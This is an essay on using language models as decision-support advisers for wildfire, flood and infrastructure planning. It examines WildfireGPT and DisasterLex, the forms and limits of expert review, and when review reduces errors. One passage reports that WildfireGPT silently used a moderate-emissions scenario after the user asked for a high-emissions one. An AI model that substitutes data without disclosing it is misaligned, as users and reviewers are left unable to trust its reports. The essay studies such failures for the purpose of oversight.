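# Language models as advisers in natural-hazard response and infrastructure planning: the case for keeping human experts in the loop

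## Who decides in a disaster, and where a language model comes in

Large language models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, are computer programs that answer questions and write text. Researchers and companies now build them into tools for people who deal with wildfires, floods and storms, and for those who plan the power, water and transport systems these hazards damage. The tools offer decision support, which means they give information or advice to a person who keeps the authority to decide. Their builders mostly present them as a complement to expert judgement. How well this works depends a good deal on who that person is, how much time they have, and what can go wrong before the advice arrives.

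### The phases of a disaster and the people who decide

Disaster management is usually divided into four phases, as in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management*, a survey by Lei, Dong and colleagues (2025). Mitigation means finding risks and reducing them in advance, for example through building codes, zoning or levees. Preparedness covers plans, training and public education. Response deals with immediate needs such as rescue and supplies, and recovery is the social and physical rebuilding afterwards. *Five Key Areas of Emergency Management*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), instead lists prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery, with preparedness as a continuous cycle. The stages overlap in both schemes, since a town may still be repairing flood damage while it redraws its zoning for the next flood.

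The emergency manager coordinates a jurisdiction's preparation, response and recovery, but somebody else often makes the big decisions. FEMA's *Local Elected and Appointed Officials Quick Reference Guide* (2025) assigns key policy decisions to senior officials, while emergency managers work with other agencies to assess risks and run the response. The Federal Highway Administration's *Using Highways During Evacuation Operations for Events with Advance Notice* describes a single official with the authority to order an evacuation, who gathers recommendations from planners, first responders and transport staff. Weather forecasters also advise on evacuations. The State of Rhode Island's *How Evacuation Decisions Are Made* explains that, for hurricanes, local and state officials hold conference calls with the National Weather Service and try to get people out of storm-surge zones in daylight and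 before winds of 39 miles per hour arrive.

Utility operators make some decisions themselves, such as when to cut the power to keep lines from starting fires. Engineers and planners decide what gets built, where, and to what standard.

In a fast-moving fire, commanders in the field may have the authority to choose evacuation zones, even if an organisation chart suggests that it rests much higher up. The Eaton Fire broke out near Altadena, California, on January 7, 2025. According to a synopsis of an outside review that Los Angeles County published, Incident Command, the commanders running the response, chose the zones, and the county's emergency office then sent the alerts.

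### Fast decisions and slow ones

That night also shows how little time responders have to decide. High winds had grounded all aircraft at 6:45 p.m., so commanders could not follow the fire from the air. At about 2:18 a.m. a fire crew radioed that the front appeared to be moving west along the foothills. Incident Command started looking at more zones and at about 3:00 directed the emergency office to send new orders. The alerts went out at 3:25 and were the first to cover areas west of Altadena's Lake Avenue. According to Los Angeles County, the main front did not cross that street until after 5:00. But spot fires had got there earlier, and the first confirmed building fire west of the avenue was at 12:55 a.m.

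The Eaton Fire killed 19 people, many of them in west Altadena. The harm was clear within hours, but people still disagree about whether anyone made a mistake. According to Hey SoCal's *Investigation finds no fault in Eaton Fire evacuation decisions* (2026), the consultants Citygate Associates concluded in May 2026 that the evacuation orders were not late, given that commanders had no live aerial information. Survivors' groups rejected the finding, and the director of one said her own alert came at 5:45 a.m.

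Ordering everyone out early also has drawbacks. In *Planning Considerations* (2019), its guidance on evacuation and sheltering, FEMA asks officials to weigh the risk that an evacuation may prove costly, hazardous or unnecessary against the deaths that a late one can cause. Waiting for better information may improve the decision, but it uses up time people need to leave.

Planners have more time to decide than emergency responders do. An engineer who sets a drainage standard chooses the size of storm that the pipes must carry, and a utility that routes a power line chooses which slopes it will cross. Both can spend months on the decision, commission a second opinion and hold a hearing. But if the engineer's storm estimate is too low, nobody finds out until a larger storm comes. That may take thirty years, and by then the engineer has retired and the town has relied on the estimate in deciding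 where to build.

Altadena is another example of this. Before the Eaton Fire, California's hazard maps did not class it as a high-hazard area for wildfire, and the land west of Eaton Canyon had not burned since the 1930s. The fire doesn't quite settle whether the maps were wrong, because a hazard class is a judgement about odds and this was one fire. People who make response decisions get quick but disputed feedback, while planners may get almost none, which makes it hard for them, or anyone building a tool for them, to learn from results.

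### How a language model produces an answer

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), a study of disaster-preparedness surveys, gives essentially this definition. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probabilities come from training on enormous amounts of writing, so the result is usually fluent and often correct. But the model doesn't look anything up during this process. If someone asks about a substation that never appeared in the training text, it can still produce a plausible but false description. Researchers call such errors hallucinations, and Lei and colleagues list false evacuation routes and misdirected supplies among the dangers.

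Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the common remedy. Before the model writes, other software searches a database or document collection and adds what it finds to the model's input, usually with an instruction to answer from that material. The model still predicts tokens, but if the search succeeds, the correct figure is in the text it predicts from. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* rates this as a partial fix, which seems right because the search can fetch the wrong material and the model can write more than the material supports.

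Lei and colleagues found that researchers have tried language models for picking out rescue requests on social media, estimating flood depth from photographs, drafting warnings and evacuation plans, assessing damaged buildings and writing recovery strategies. Most of this work concerns disaster response. *Large language model applications in disaster management* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reviews 70 studies, of which 37 are about detecting events and eight are about coordinating action. Both reviews include older models such as BERT, which classify text rather than write it, so their totals overstate the amount of research on models that advise people.

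### One question, followed to a decision

Suppose a county planner wants to know how wildfire might threaten an electrical substation over the next thirty years. This example follows the steps of WildfireGPT, a prototype that Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe in *A RAG-Based Multi-Agent LLM System for Natural Hazard Resilience and Adaptation*. It runs on GPT-4-turbo, a model from 2023. Newer models may well make mistakes less often, but most RAG systems produce advice in roughly the same stages.

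The planner begins by answering questions about profession, main concern, location, time frame and scope. The model turns the place name into a latitude and longitude, and the planner checks the point on a map. The program then proposes which data to fetch and what literature to search, and the planner can change this plan.

Location errors can enter at this step. If the point is placed in the next valley and the planner doesn't look closely, every later figure will be for the wrong place. The same mistake is harder to see when software matches coordinates to cells in a grid of climate projections. Xie and colleagues gave Perplexity, a commercial search assistant, a file of gridded projections and asked about Las Vegas, New Mexico. It used cells with labels like R382C098 and R438C055, when the correct ones were around R110C303. A user who saw only the resulting numbers would have had no reason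 to doubt them.

WildfireGPT then retrieves the data it holds for the area within 36 kilometres of the point. The main data are Fire Weather Index scores, which measure how far the weather favours fire, for 1995–2004, 2045–2054 and 2085–2094. The program averages the scores by season and sorts them into six classes from low to very extreme. It can also fetch fire incidents from 2015 to 2023, the three nearest tree-ring or sediment records of older fires, and census figures.

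Wrong data can enter at this step even when the location is right. In one trial, a risk analyst concerned with energy infrastructure in Denver asked for projections under RCP 8.5, a scenario of very high greenhouse-gas emissions. The database held only RCP 4.5, a more moderate scenario, so WildfireGPT used that without mentioning the switch in its answer. For a substation that has to last for decades, this could make the projected climate look milder than the analyst meant to assume.

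The literature search selects papers on topics similar to the query, without checking whether a finding from one forest holds in another. The software converts the query and each paper's abstract into lists of numbers, q and d, and scores their similarity as (q · d) / (|q| |d|), the cosine of the angle between them. It then gives the model the three abstracts with the highest scores. A search about protecting power lines near Covington, Virginia, returned a general paper on clearing flammable vegetation, and experts noticed that advice for a Virginia homeowner rested on West Coast studies.

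When the model then writes its answer, it may infer more than the data support. For Las Vegas, New Mexico, WildfireGPT reported an average spring index of 13.1 for 1995–2004, 17.31 for mid-century and 23.82 for the end of the century, a rise from medium to high. These figures were useful, and the model had not made them up. But the answer also described the mid-century change as a slight increase in general, although the autumn figure fell from 19.31 to 16.25. In another session, about Mora County in the same state, it wrote that spring risk would rise from medium to potentially high, although the retrieved data rated both future periods medium.

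The planner's question requires a larger inference than either of these. The index measures weather, not the brush along the substation's fence or the condition of the equipment inside. A seasonal average also obscures the one day of extreme wind when a fire is most likely to get out of control. Going straight from the index to "the substation is at medium risk" therefore leaves out most of the engineering analysis.

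Some information is missing altogether. WildfireGPT's incident records stop in 2023, so they would not include a fire that burned off the nearby slope in 2024. This gap matters only modestly for a thirty-year question, and the planner can phone the fire district, but it would make an answer about tonight nearly useless. Some systems fetch official alerts as agencies issue them, as Lei and colleagues describe, but retrieval can only find what someone has recorded, so it could not have given the Eaton commanders the aerial view they lost because of the wind.

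The last stage before the decision is human review, perhaps by an engineer at the utility. Some errors are much easier to catch than others. The reviewer can see a wrong location on a map, and can catch an overstated trend by comparing the sentence with the table. The reviewer will discover a switched scenario only by asking which one the program used. Missing information is the hardest to catch, because nothing on the page shows that it was left out.

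Review can also fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Even experts may be prone to a related problem. Those who tried WildfireGPT tended to forgive claims that went beyond the retrieved material, and Xie and colleagues suspect they were filling the gaps from their own knowledge. If so, an expert might approve an answer that is sound only when combined with that knowledge, and a planner who lacks it would then use the incomplete answer.

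The program's final output is a recommendation. Given the profile of a power-grid manager, it suggested widening the cleared strip around transmission lines and replacing wooden poles with steel or reinforced concrete. Our planner probably doesn't own the substation, so the advice goes to the utility or the county board, which decides whether to spend the money. By then it may be a single paragraph in a long document, without the grid cells or the emissions scenario it was based on.

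### Four jobs for the human

"Human in the loop" can describe several quite different jobs, and it matters which one a builder has in mind.

One use of a language model is as a writing aid. A planner drafting a county's hazard plan asks the model for a summary or a list of options and keeps what seems sound. The planner remains the author, but the plan may take on the model's emphasis along with its sentences.

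A qualified person can also approve each output, so that nothing the model writes takes effect until that person has accepted, changed or rejected it. This is the strict meaning of an expert in the loop. WildfireGPT has two early approval steps, where the user confirms the profile and then the plan. But the user may not be an expert, and one of the program's test profiles was a homeowner.

A person may instead supervise, watching a system that runs by itself and stepping in when something looks wrong. The facilitator in the WildfireGPT sessions did this. In one session, the program treated the conversation as finished and never moved on to the plan. The facilitator often had to correct failures of this kind. Supervised advice goes out even when the person is away, instead of waiting as it would for an approver.

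Finally, someone may review the output only afterwards, by scoring a sample of last month's answers. This can improve the next version of the system, but it doesn't help anyone who has already acted on a bad answer.

The time available largely determines which of these is possible. A utility that spends a year deciding about a substation can have an engineer approve every page. At Eaton, about 25 minutes passed between the command to send new orders and the alerts, and an approval step for machine-written text would have to fit within a similar interval or lengthen it. This pushes response work towards supervision, where a missed error reaches the public at once. Planning allows time for approval, but the engineer may never learn which approvals were mistakes.

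## The arguments for keeping experts in charge, and the arguments against

Having an expert approve a model's advice takes time and money, so there should be a reason for it. Builders of these systems often recommend it in a sentence or two of an ethics statement. Several arguments could support it, but they don't all support the same arrangement, and some will weaken as models improve.

### What the builders write

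*SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for grading language models' answers about natural hazards. Shomee and colleagues write that such systems "should complement rather than replace human expert judgment", particularly where public safety and critical infrastructure are at stake. They don't directly say why, but they note nearby that the test questions are synthetic and may miss the complexity of real hazards, that the research literature covers some regions thinly, and that high scores can create false confidence. These are good reasons to distrust a score, but they support keeping an expert only if the expert will notice what the score missed, and Shomee and colleagues don't argue for that.

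*Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can draft recommendations from reports on care homes, foster care and child protection. It says the method is meant "to facilitate rather than replace practitioners", but this is closer to a disclaimer than an argument, since the only reason it gives is the nature of the field. Its results are a better argument for keeping experts involved. Experts judged only about 60% of the recommendations from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to be actionable. Expert-written instructions also produced better drafts than generic ones on most automatic measures, so expertise seems to help both before and after the model writes a draft.

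Xiao, Basu and colleagues (2026) make the argument most fully in *DisasterLex*. Their program answers questions about hazards in Texas from 36 tables of government data. If an analyst asks how many hospitals in a county are in flood zones, the program looks up "flood" and "hospitals" in a hand-built graph of 107 concepts and finds the tables linked to them. It then gives a language model the 12 relevant columns out of 150, and the model uses them to write a database query.

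Xiao and colleagues want a qualified emergency-management analyst to review the program's output before anyone acts on it. They rule out letting it make operational decisions autonomously or generate evacuation orders. One concern is that somebody might connect its recommendations directly to dispatch or evacuation systems, where an error could kill people. Another is that the program uses categories modelled on the Incident Command System, the standard American structure for running an emergency response. This may make its confident answers look more authoritative than they are, leading hurried operators to defer to them. That risk is a reason for caution, but it also weakens the case for human review, since an operator who defers to the program is a poor reviewer. Xiao and colleagues would require training on the system's limits before any deployment.

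Their test results suggest a simpler reason for keeping experts in charge. On 75 questions, the program scored between 1.65 and 3.56 out of 5, depending on which of seven models it used. On questions that required combining several tables, the best score was 2.96. The seven were mostly small or inexpensive models, and none was among the strongest of 2026, so this reason may not hold for stronger models.

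DisasterLex also grades each request's criticality from 1 to 5, which determines how strong its recommendations may be. Grades 1 and 2 allow informational advice, 3 allows active response, and 4 and 5 allow what its instructions call "life-safety missions". Xiao and colleagues present the grading as a way to alert reviewers to uncertainty. But the model sets the grade from the wording of the request. A storm that "has struck" gets a 4, and any Category 5 hurricane gets a 5. The grade therefore measures how bad the emergency is, not how reliable the answer is, and the strongest recommendations come when the reviewer probably has the least time to check them.

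The ban on evacuation orders also doesn't cover requests to identify evacuation zones, which the program accepts. Choosing the zones was most of the decision in the Eaton Fire.

Some researchers are less cautious. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) concludes that models can "autonomously generate" accurate situation reports, and that automated scoring can be a credible proxy for expert review. The difference in caution may be partly because situation reports don't order people to evacuate.

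Emergency managers seem to agree with the cautious builders. In workshops for a Virginia Tech case study, *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), they said that AI must supplement human judgement when lives are at stake. Shams reached a similar view in *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management?* after reviewing 27 articles and reports, but found that most of this work was conceptual or relied on simulations. So there is wide agreement that people should stay in charge, but very little evidence comparing outcomes with and without human control.

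### Local knowledge and rare events

Good decisions in a disaster often depend on facts nobody has written down, such as which culvert clogs with leaves or which family has no car. A language model can't look these up, so, the argument goes, someone who knows the place has to check its advice.

Recorded facts can be coarse. The DisasterLex tables divide Texas into hexagons of about 0.74 square kilometres and count the hospitals in each, but the count doesn't show whether a hospital keeps its generator in the basement. A far more capable model would also lack that information, though it might generate a question about it. The hospital's engineer would then have to be reachable, but wouldn't necessarily need the authority to approve the final answer. The argument from local knowledge also depends on the expert being local. A consultant two states away may have less information about the county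 than a model with access to its drainage records. The need for local knowledge therefore supports consulting local people more strongly than it supports putting an expert in charge.

A test measures how well a system handles cases like those in the test. All 75 DisasterLex questions, for example, concern Texas, and nearly half are about floods or hurricanes. But the worst disasters tend to combine circumstances that nobody has seen together before, so a good score is weak evidence of how a system will handle them. This is a reason to keep a person there who can improvise. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, a study of blame after accidents with automated systems, Elish (2019) observes that most accidents are "edge cases", the engineers' term for combinations of circumstances that designers could not anticipate.

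A much more capable model might handle an unprecedented fire very well, but there would still be no record of such fires from which to show this in advance. The same is true of people. An emergency manager may face one catastrophic fire in a career, while the model's training text describes hundreds.

Handing rare cases to a human can also go badly. Elish recounts the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, which disabled the autopilot and left the pilots in control. Two of the three had flown mostly Airbus aircraft, where pilots spend more time monitoring than steering. One of them pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. An agency that relies on human judgement in extraordinary events probably has to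 let its staff keep making decisions in ordinary ones.

### When one mistake costs more than another

Missing a disaster usually does far more harm than a false alarm. A model optimized only to be right as often as possible does not account for this difference, so perhaps someone who understands the consequences should decide.

Weather forecasters have a standard rule for such cases, which Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain. Suppose that protective action costs C, and that it avoids a loss L if the hazard arrives. With a probability p of the hazard, the expected loss from doing nothing is p × L. Acting is worthwhile when this exceeds C, which means when

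p > C / L

One of their examples is a governor who may have to evacuate a coastal city. If evacuation costs a tenth of the loss it would avoid, the governor should order it once the probability of a hurricane strike passes 10%. A governor who waited until a strike was more likely than not would be using a threshold five times too high.

This rule doesn't require a human. A model can do the division, and a better model would probably estimate p more accurately. But the model has to produce a probability, and WildfireGPT's phrase about Mora County, "potentially high", isn't one.

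The rule also assumes that everyone heeds warnings. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith modeled what happens when false alarms make people stop listening. Suppose an agency issues a warning whenever the probability exceeds a threshold t, and a share q of the public complies. If protective action costs very little relative to the loss, and every forecast probability is equally common, the benefit of the warnings is proportional to q(1 − t²). If q is fixed, the agency should set t close to zero. But if people trust warnings more when they are rarer, q rises with t. In the simplest case q = t, so the benefit is proportional to t(1 − t²), which is greatest when t is 1/√3, or about 58%.

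So the best threshold for a warning could be far above C / L. The exact figure shouldn't be relied on heavily, because Roulston and Smith assumed, rather than measured, the link between false alarms and compliance. They also found that the adjustment matters less for extreme events, where it would cut expected costs by under 5% if the public is quick to lose patience. Still, an official who has watched a town ignore three sirens in a row may know something useful about q, and a survey could put some of that knowledge into a form a model can use.

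The argument from unequal costs seems the most likely of the arguments for expert control to fail as models improve, because software can apply the costs once somebody has supplied them.

### Choices between values

Somebody still has to decide what goes into L. L includes deaths and lost homes, C includes the distress of people who evacuate unnecessarily, and no measurement can settle how these compare. Measurement also can't settle whom to rescue first, a choice that Shams says calls for ethical and cultural sensitivity, or whether a levee should protect the business district or the poorer streets downstream. If facts can't settle such choices, and the people affected have a right to question and remove whoever makes them, then even a model that predicts very well shouldn't make them.

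This argument applies almost equally to more capable models, but it doesn't favour experts very much either. A hydraulic engineer's licence gives them no special authority to decide whose street floods, so elected officials should make that decision. The expert's task is then to show officials which technical settings involve such choices. As a small example, DisasterLex caps the criticality of any planning question at 3, which limits what the program may recommend about a disaster that hasn't happened yet. The developers presumably had a sensible reason for the cap, but a county might disagree with it if it wants bolder advice before hurricane season.

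### Accountability, and who takes the blame

When a public decision harms people, somebody should have to explain it and be able to lose their job over it. A very capable model might explain its decisions better than most officials do, but nobody can dismiss it or vote it out in any sense that would satisfy a bereaved family. The law also gives particular officials the power to order an evacuation, and residents may not accept an order from another source as legitimate. Both are reasons to keep a named person in charge however good models become, although legislators could partly address the first by making developers liable.

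Naming a person as responsible doesn't give that person control. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas in Elish's cases the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

One of these cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps feeding cooling water to the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generators, so the operators inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe that clogged that night, and had kept the reactor running.

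Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and the lawsuits focused on the computer and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. An operator is more likely to become a crumple zone right after a highly publicised accident. A late evacuation order makes the news within hours, so an emergency manager who approved a model's advice would be at greater risk of blame. The builders' disclaimers could increase that risk, since stating that "a qualified analyst must review the output" also identifies whom to blame.

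Elish notes that automation has made flying much safer overall, and objects only to giving people responsibility without the means to exercise it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four things that an effective overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and fitting intentions. An officer asked to approve a list of evacuation zones may be alert and conscientious, but lacks the first two if they can't see the data behind the list and have no authority to delay the alert.

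*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes such arrangements as "fictional human oversight" and calls for explicit tests of a reviewer's power to review. An agency could run one during a drill by putting known errors into the model's advice and counting how many the officer catches and stops.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people notice when their control is only nominal. In its experiment, 274 people watched a simulated delivery drone go through ten emergencies. Software showed six possible actions and, for some participants, greyed out all but four, two or one of them. It always left the correct action available, except in a last round in which the drone crashed whatever they chose. Only participants left with a single action did better, and they also felt less responsible for the crash. The participants were recruited online and presumably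 had little drone experience, and the software was unrealistically reliable. But an emergency officer who can only approve or do nothing is in much the same position as the participants with one action, and an inquiry may hold that officer responsible anyway.

### One model in many counties

Another argument for human judgement doesn't require experts to be any better than the model. Suppose fifty counties face a storm, and each has a 2% chance of making a serious mistake. If fifty experts decide independently, about one county gets it wrong and its neighbours can help. If all fifty rely on one model with a fault that shows up in 2% of storms, usually no county gets it wrong, but in one storm in fifty they all do. The average number of mistakes is the same, but it is much harder to recover when every county makes one at once.

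DisasterLex shows how such a fault could arise. A higher score means a more resilient community on one of its indices and a more vulnerable one on another. If the builders entered either index backwards, the ranking of every county in Texas could be reversed. Switching to another language model might not help, because all seven that Xiao and colleagues tested rely on the same hand-built graph. Their test might not reveal an error in the graph either. The correct answers to the questions about causes came from the graph itself, so, as they acknowledge, those questions test only whether an answer follows the graph.

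A more capable model would make fewer mistakes, but more agencies would then rely on it, so each remaining mistake would spread further. However, experts also share errors, because they read the same textbooks and use the same hazard maps. California's map of Altadena, for example, would have misled any planner who trusted it. Shared errors are also easier to correct in software than among engineers, because a developer can fix every copy at once.

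Human review restores independence only if the reviewers reach their judgments independently. Fifty experts who start from the same machine-written draft may well repeat its mistakes. Asking them to form a view before they read the draft would help, at least when there is time.

### When review reduces mistakes

None of this shows whether a reviewer makes the advice more accurate. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that developers build AI to overcome human imperfections and then appoint humans to oversee it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers can miss a system's errors and introduce errors of their own.

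A little arithmetic helps here. Let the model give wrong answers at rate e. The reviewer corrects a share d of the wrong answers and spoils a share f of the right ones. The error rate after review is e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f, so review reduces errors when

e × d > (1 − e) × f

The values of d and f below are invented for illustration.

| Model's error rate (e) | Errors corrected (d) | Right answers spoiled (f) | Errors removed | Errors added | Error rate after review |
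|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 60% | 2% | 0.6% | 1.98% | 2.38% |
| 5% | 10% | 2% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| 1% | 60% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.495% | 0.895% |

When a model is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who catches most errors and rarely spoils a right answer still more than doubles the error rate, because there are so many right answers to spoil. With these values of d and f, review stops helping once the model's error rate falls below about 3.2%, so an upgrade to the model can make a previously valuable reviewer harmful. Spoiling fewer answers makes a large difference, as the last row shows, and an agency might achieve that by requiring a written reason or a second opinion before anyone overrules the model.

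The result can reverse if model errors and spoiled answers do unequal harm. If a model error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled answer, then at an error rate of 1%, review removes 6 units of harm (10 × 0.6) per 100 answers and adds 1.98. At that error rate, review is justified if the ratio is above about 3.3. But a spoiled answer may also do more harm than a model error, as when a reviewer talks the county out of an evacuation that the model had rightly recommended.

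The reviewer's performance probably also changes with the model's. Elish cites research finding that pilots' awareness generally declines as automation increases. A reviewer who has read two hundred good answers in a row may check the next one less carefully. If so, d falls as e falls, and the third row of the table shows how much damage a low d can do even with a fairly poor model.

The formula also leaves out delay. Experts are scarce, and during a large fire the person qualified to check a model's evacuation advice is likely to have other urgent work. Waiting for that person could cause more deaths than the errors the review would correct.

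An agency can instead review only the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose the model is wrong 1% of the time overall, but a tenth of its answers carry a warning sign, such as missing data, and 6% of these answers are wrong. If the reviewer from the table's first row checks only the flagged answers, the overall error rate falls from 1% to about 0.83%, whereas checking every answer would raise it to 2.38%.

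This works only if the software can detect when an answer is poorly supported. DisasterLex scores highest on disclosing missing data, at up to 4.56 out of 5. It relies partly on fixed rules, such as treating −999 in a column of vulnerability scores as "no data", and those rules can catch only the gaps its builders listed.

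## Experts rating a working system: the WildfireGPT study

Fixed rules can catch the gaps that a system's builders thought of, and people usually hope that an expert will catch the rest. In the evaluation of WildfireGPT, the program from the substation example, specialists in wildfire and infrastructure used the system in ten case studies and graded its answers as they appeared. The grades were excellent, but they measured something narrower than whether the advice was right.

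### How WildfireGPT divides the work

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy centre, built WildfireGPT with colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. Its three "agents" are all GPT-4-turbo, each running under different instructions. The profile agent asks the user five set questions, one at a time, and accepts "I don't know" as an answer. The planning agent's instructions describe the wildfire datasets, include one example of a good plan, and require the user's agreement before the program continues. The analyst agent then fetches fire-weather projections, fire records, census figures and research abstracts, and keeps the user's profile and plan in its instructions while it writes. A fourth component passes the conversation from one agent to the next.

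Some of the safeguards are ordinary code. The program checks each paper's identifier against a registry of publications and drops the link if the title or authors don't match. If it finds no wildfire data for a location, it displays a prewritten warning that its advice is preliminary and that the user should investigate further or consult an expert.

Xie and colleagues tested what the profile adds by asking the program for advice on making forests more resilient to wildfire and varying how much information it had about the user. With no profile, the advice included international cooperation and smaller carbon footprints. With the profile of a power-grid manager in Virginia, it included smoke and temperature sensors along the grid. They also tested five professions in the same place. The program recommended thinning and controlled burns to all five, and fire-resistant materials to everyone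 except the civil engineer. This omission is odd, since the engineer would probably specify the materials.

Argonne National Laboratory has since made WildfireGPT the first module of a broader assistant for resilience planning. According to the laboratory's undated project page, *Argonne Resilience AI Assistant (ARAIA)*, the work began with support from the Department of Homeland Security and continued with funding from the Department of Energy's Grid Deployment Office. The laboratory describes the assistant as useful for planning and emergency management, and presents evaluation by experts as "ensuring its reliability", a much stronger claim than the published evaluation can support.

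### A comparison with two other assistants

Xie and colleagues first compared WildfireGPT with two systems that a planner might otherwise use. ChatClimate is a chatbot that draws on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and Perplexity is the search assistant that picked the wrong grid cells for Las Vegas, New Mexico. The researchers used 20 prompts from their case studies, made up of ten requests for data about a place and ten questions that called for evidence. The denominators vary because some criteria didn't apply to every answer.

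| Criterion | WildfireGPT | ChatClimate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied relevant data | 9/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| Data specific to the location | 9/9 | 0/6 | 4/7 |
| Data accurate | 8/9 | not tested | 2/8 |
| Drew on outside knowledge | 7/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
| Used authoritative sources | 7/7 | 7/7 | 6/10 |
| Relevant to the context | 10/10 | 4/10 | 10/10 |

*WildfireGPT* (Xie, Mallick and colleagues, 2024), another version of the work, reports Perplexity's accuracy as 2/9, but the rows of its table add up to 2/8. With either figure, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few prompts.

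The test favoured WildfireGPT, though. The prompts came from its own case studies and often asked for datasets its builders had connected to it. Perplexity had to find the right rows in an uploaded file, while WildfireGPT had purpose-written code that converts a latitude and longitude into a grid cell. The result is good evidence that such code is worth writing, but only weak evidence about which system gives wiser advice. As of late 2026, many assistants can write and run such code themselves, so the gap in accuracy is probably smaller now.

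One prompt asked for 150 years of fire history around Naperville, Illinois, which none of the three systems had. ChatClimate wrote about broad climatic shifts. Perplexity said it lacked the data, then recounted the history of the Naperville Fire Department. WildfireGPT responded as a careful analyst would, reporting that it had no such records and suggesting a look at recent fires and the projections instead.

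WildfireGPT did worse when it had data that nearly matched the request. Its one inaccurate answer in the table is the Denver case, where the user asked for a high-emissions projection (RCP 8.5) and the program used a moderate one (RCP 4.5) without disclosing the change. Software can detect and report an empty search result fairly easily. A near match may be more dangerous, because the model has plenty of real numbers to write about and nothing in the process stops it from using them.

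### Ten sessions with experts

The experts came from two divisions of Argonne. In one-hour structured interviews, they either asked about their own current projects or played the part of someone they had worked with, such as a county planner or a homeowner. A facilitator helped them operate the program. After each answer, the experts filled in a questionnaire of up to ten questions. "Yes" scored 1, "Could be better" 0.5 and "No" 0, with questions scored so that higher was always better.

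| Question | Score | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the last question | 58/60 | 96.67% |
| Relevant to the user's profession | 67.5/69 | 97.83% |
| Relevant to the user's concern | 69/69 | 100% |
| Relevant to the location | 67.5/69 | 97.83% |
| Relevant to the timeline | 68/69 | 98.55% |
| Relevant to the scope | 69/69 | 100% |
| Follows from the data and literature (entailment) | 52/56 | 92.86% |
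| Avoids jargon | 67.5/68 | 99.26% |
| Explains enough | 63/68 | 92.65% |
| Avoids redundancy | 64.5/68 | 94.85% |

These figures come from the paper's table of results, since its text swaps the last two percentages.

Six of the ten questions are about relevance, which the program's design makes easy to achieve. The user has already given their profession, concern, location, timeline and scope, and the analyst agent's instructions include all five. If a user asks about power lines near Denver over the next thirty years, an answer on that subject is relevant even if its figures are wrong.

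The experts caught some faults that only a knowledgeable person would notice. They objected when the program suggested that homeowners host community workshops, and when it gave broad advice to someone who wanted specific zoning changes. They also complained that it didn't rank its recommendations by importance and that they couldn't always trace a recommendation to its source. These are serious faults for a planner who has to defend a budget, but they lowered the program's scores by only a few points.

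The averages also hide uneven results. The session with an urban planner's questions about Beaverton, Oregon, scored 2.5 out of 5 for explanation and 1.5 out of 2 for entailment. Climate scientists tended to want shorter answers. One session about Boston, from the perspective of an atmospheric scientist, supplied 18 of the 69 answers. The overall percentages therefore reflect a scientist's needs much more than a city planner's, although the planner is closer to the intended user of these tools.

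The experts might have given lower grades if they had been asked a broader question. In an early trial that Xie, Mallick and colleagues reported in February 2024, one expert worked through two cases connected with the Hermits Peak/Calf Canyon fire, which burned more than 300,000 acres of New Mexico in 2022. The expert rated the answers to ten follow-up questions, finding seven satisfactory, two okay and one not okay, which would be 8 out of 10 on the later scale. The program changed between the two trials, so some of the difference may be real improvement. But it is also harder for an answer to be satisfactory than to be relevant to the user's location. In the study of care-home and child-protection reports by Edwards and colleagues, experts judged whether recommendations were actionable and approved only about 60% of those from GPT-4o.

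### The Denver session

In the expert session on Denver, someone took the role of a risk analyst for the energy sector. The program scored 7/7 on every relevance and accessibility question and 6.5/7 on entailment.

The expert probably missed the switch from RCP 8.5 to RCP 4.5, but the published record doesn't quite prove it. The comparison with Perplexity used a separate run of the program, and the paper doesn't print the part of the expert session where the projections appeared. However, the case description names RCP 8.5, the supplement describes a session focused on fire-weather projections and on firebreaks for transmission lines, and the database held projections only for RCP 4.5. Xie and colleagues write that the program didn't acknowledge this limitation to the user. So the expert almost certainly saw projections for the wrong scenario, but may have noticed and not minded. There is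 no way to tell from the scores.

Some of the seven answers concerned firebreaks, where the choice of scenario hardly matters. The others may also have done little practical damage, because the case looked 10 to 30 years ahead and the two scenarios differ much more towards the end of the century. But an analyst who copied the figures into a report under the heading "RCP 8.5" would have passed on a false statement, and the utility reading the report could not have detected the error.

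A separate check for accuracy would not have caught the problem either. Xie and colleagues counted how many of the statistics in the program's answers matched the data it had retrieved:

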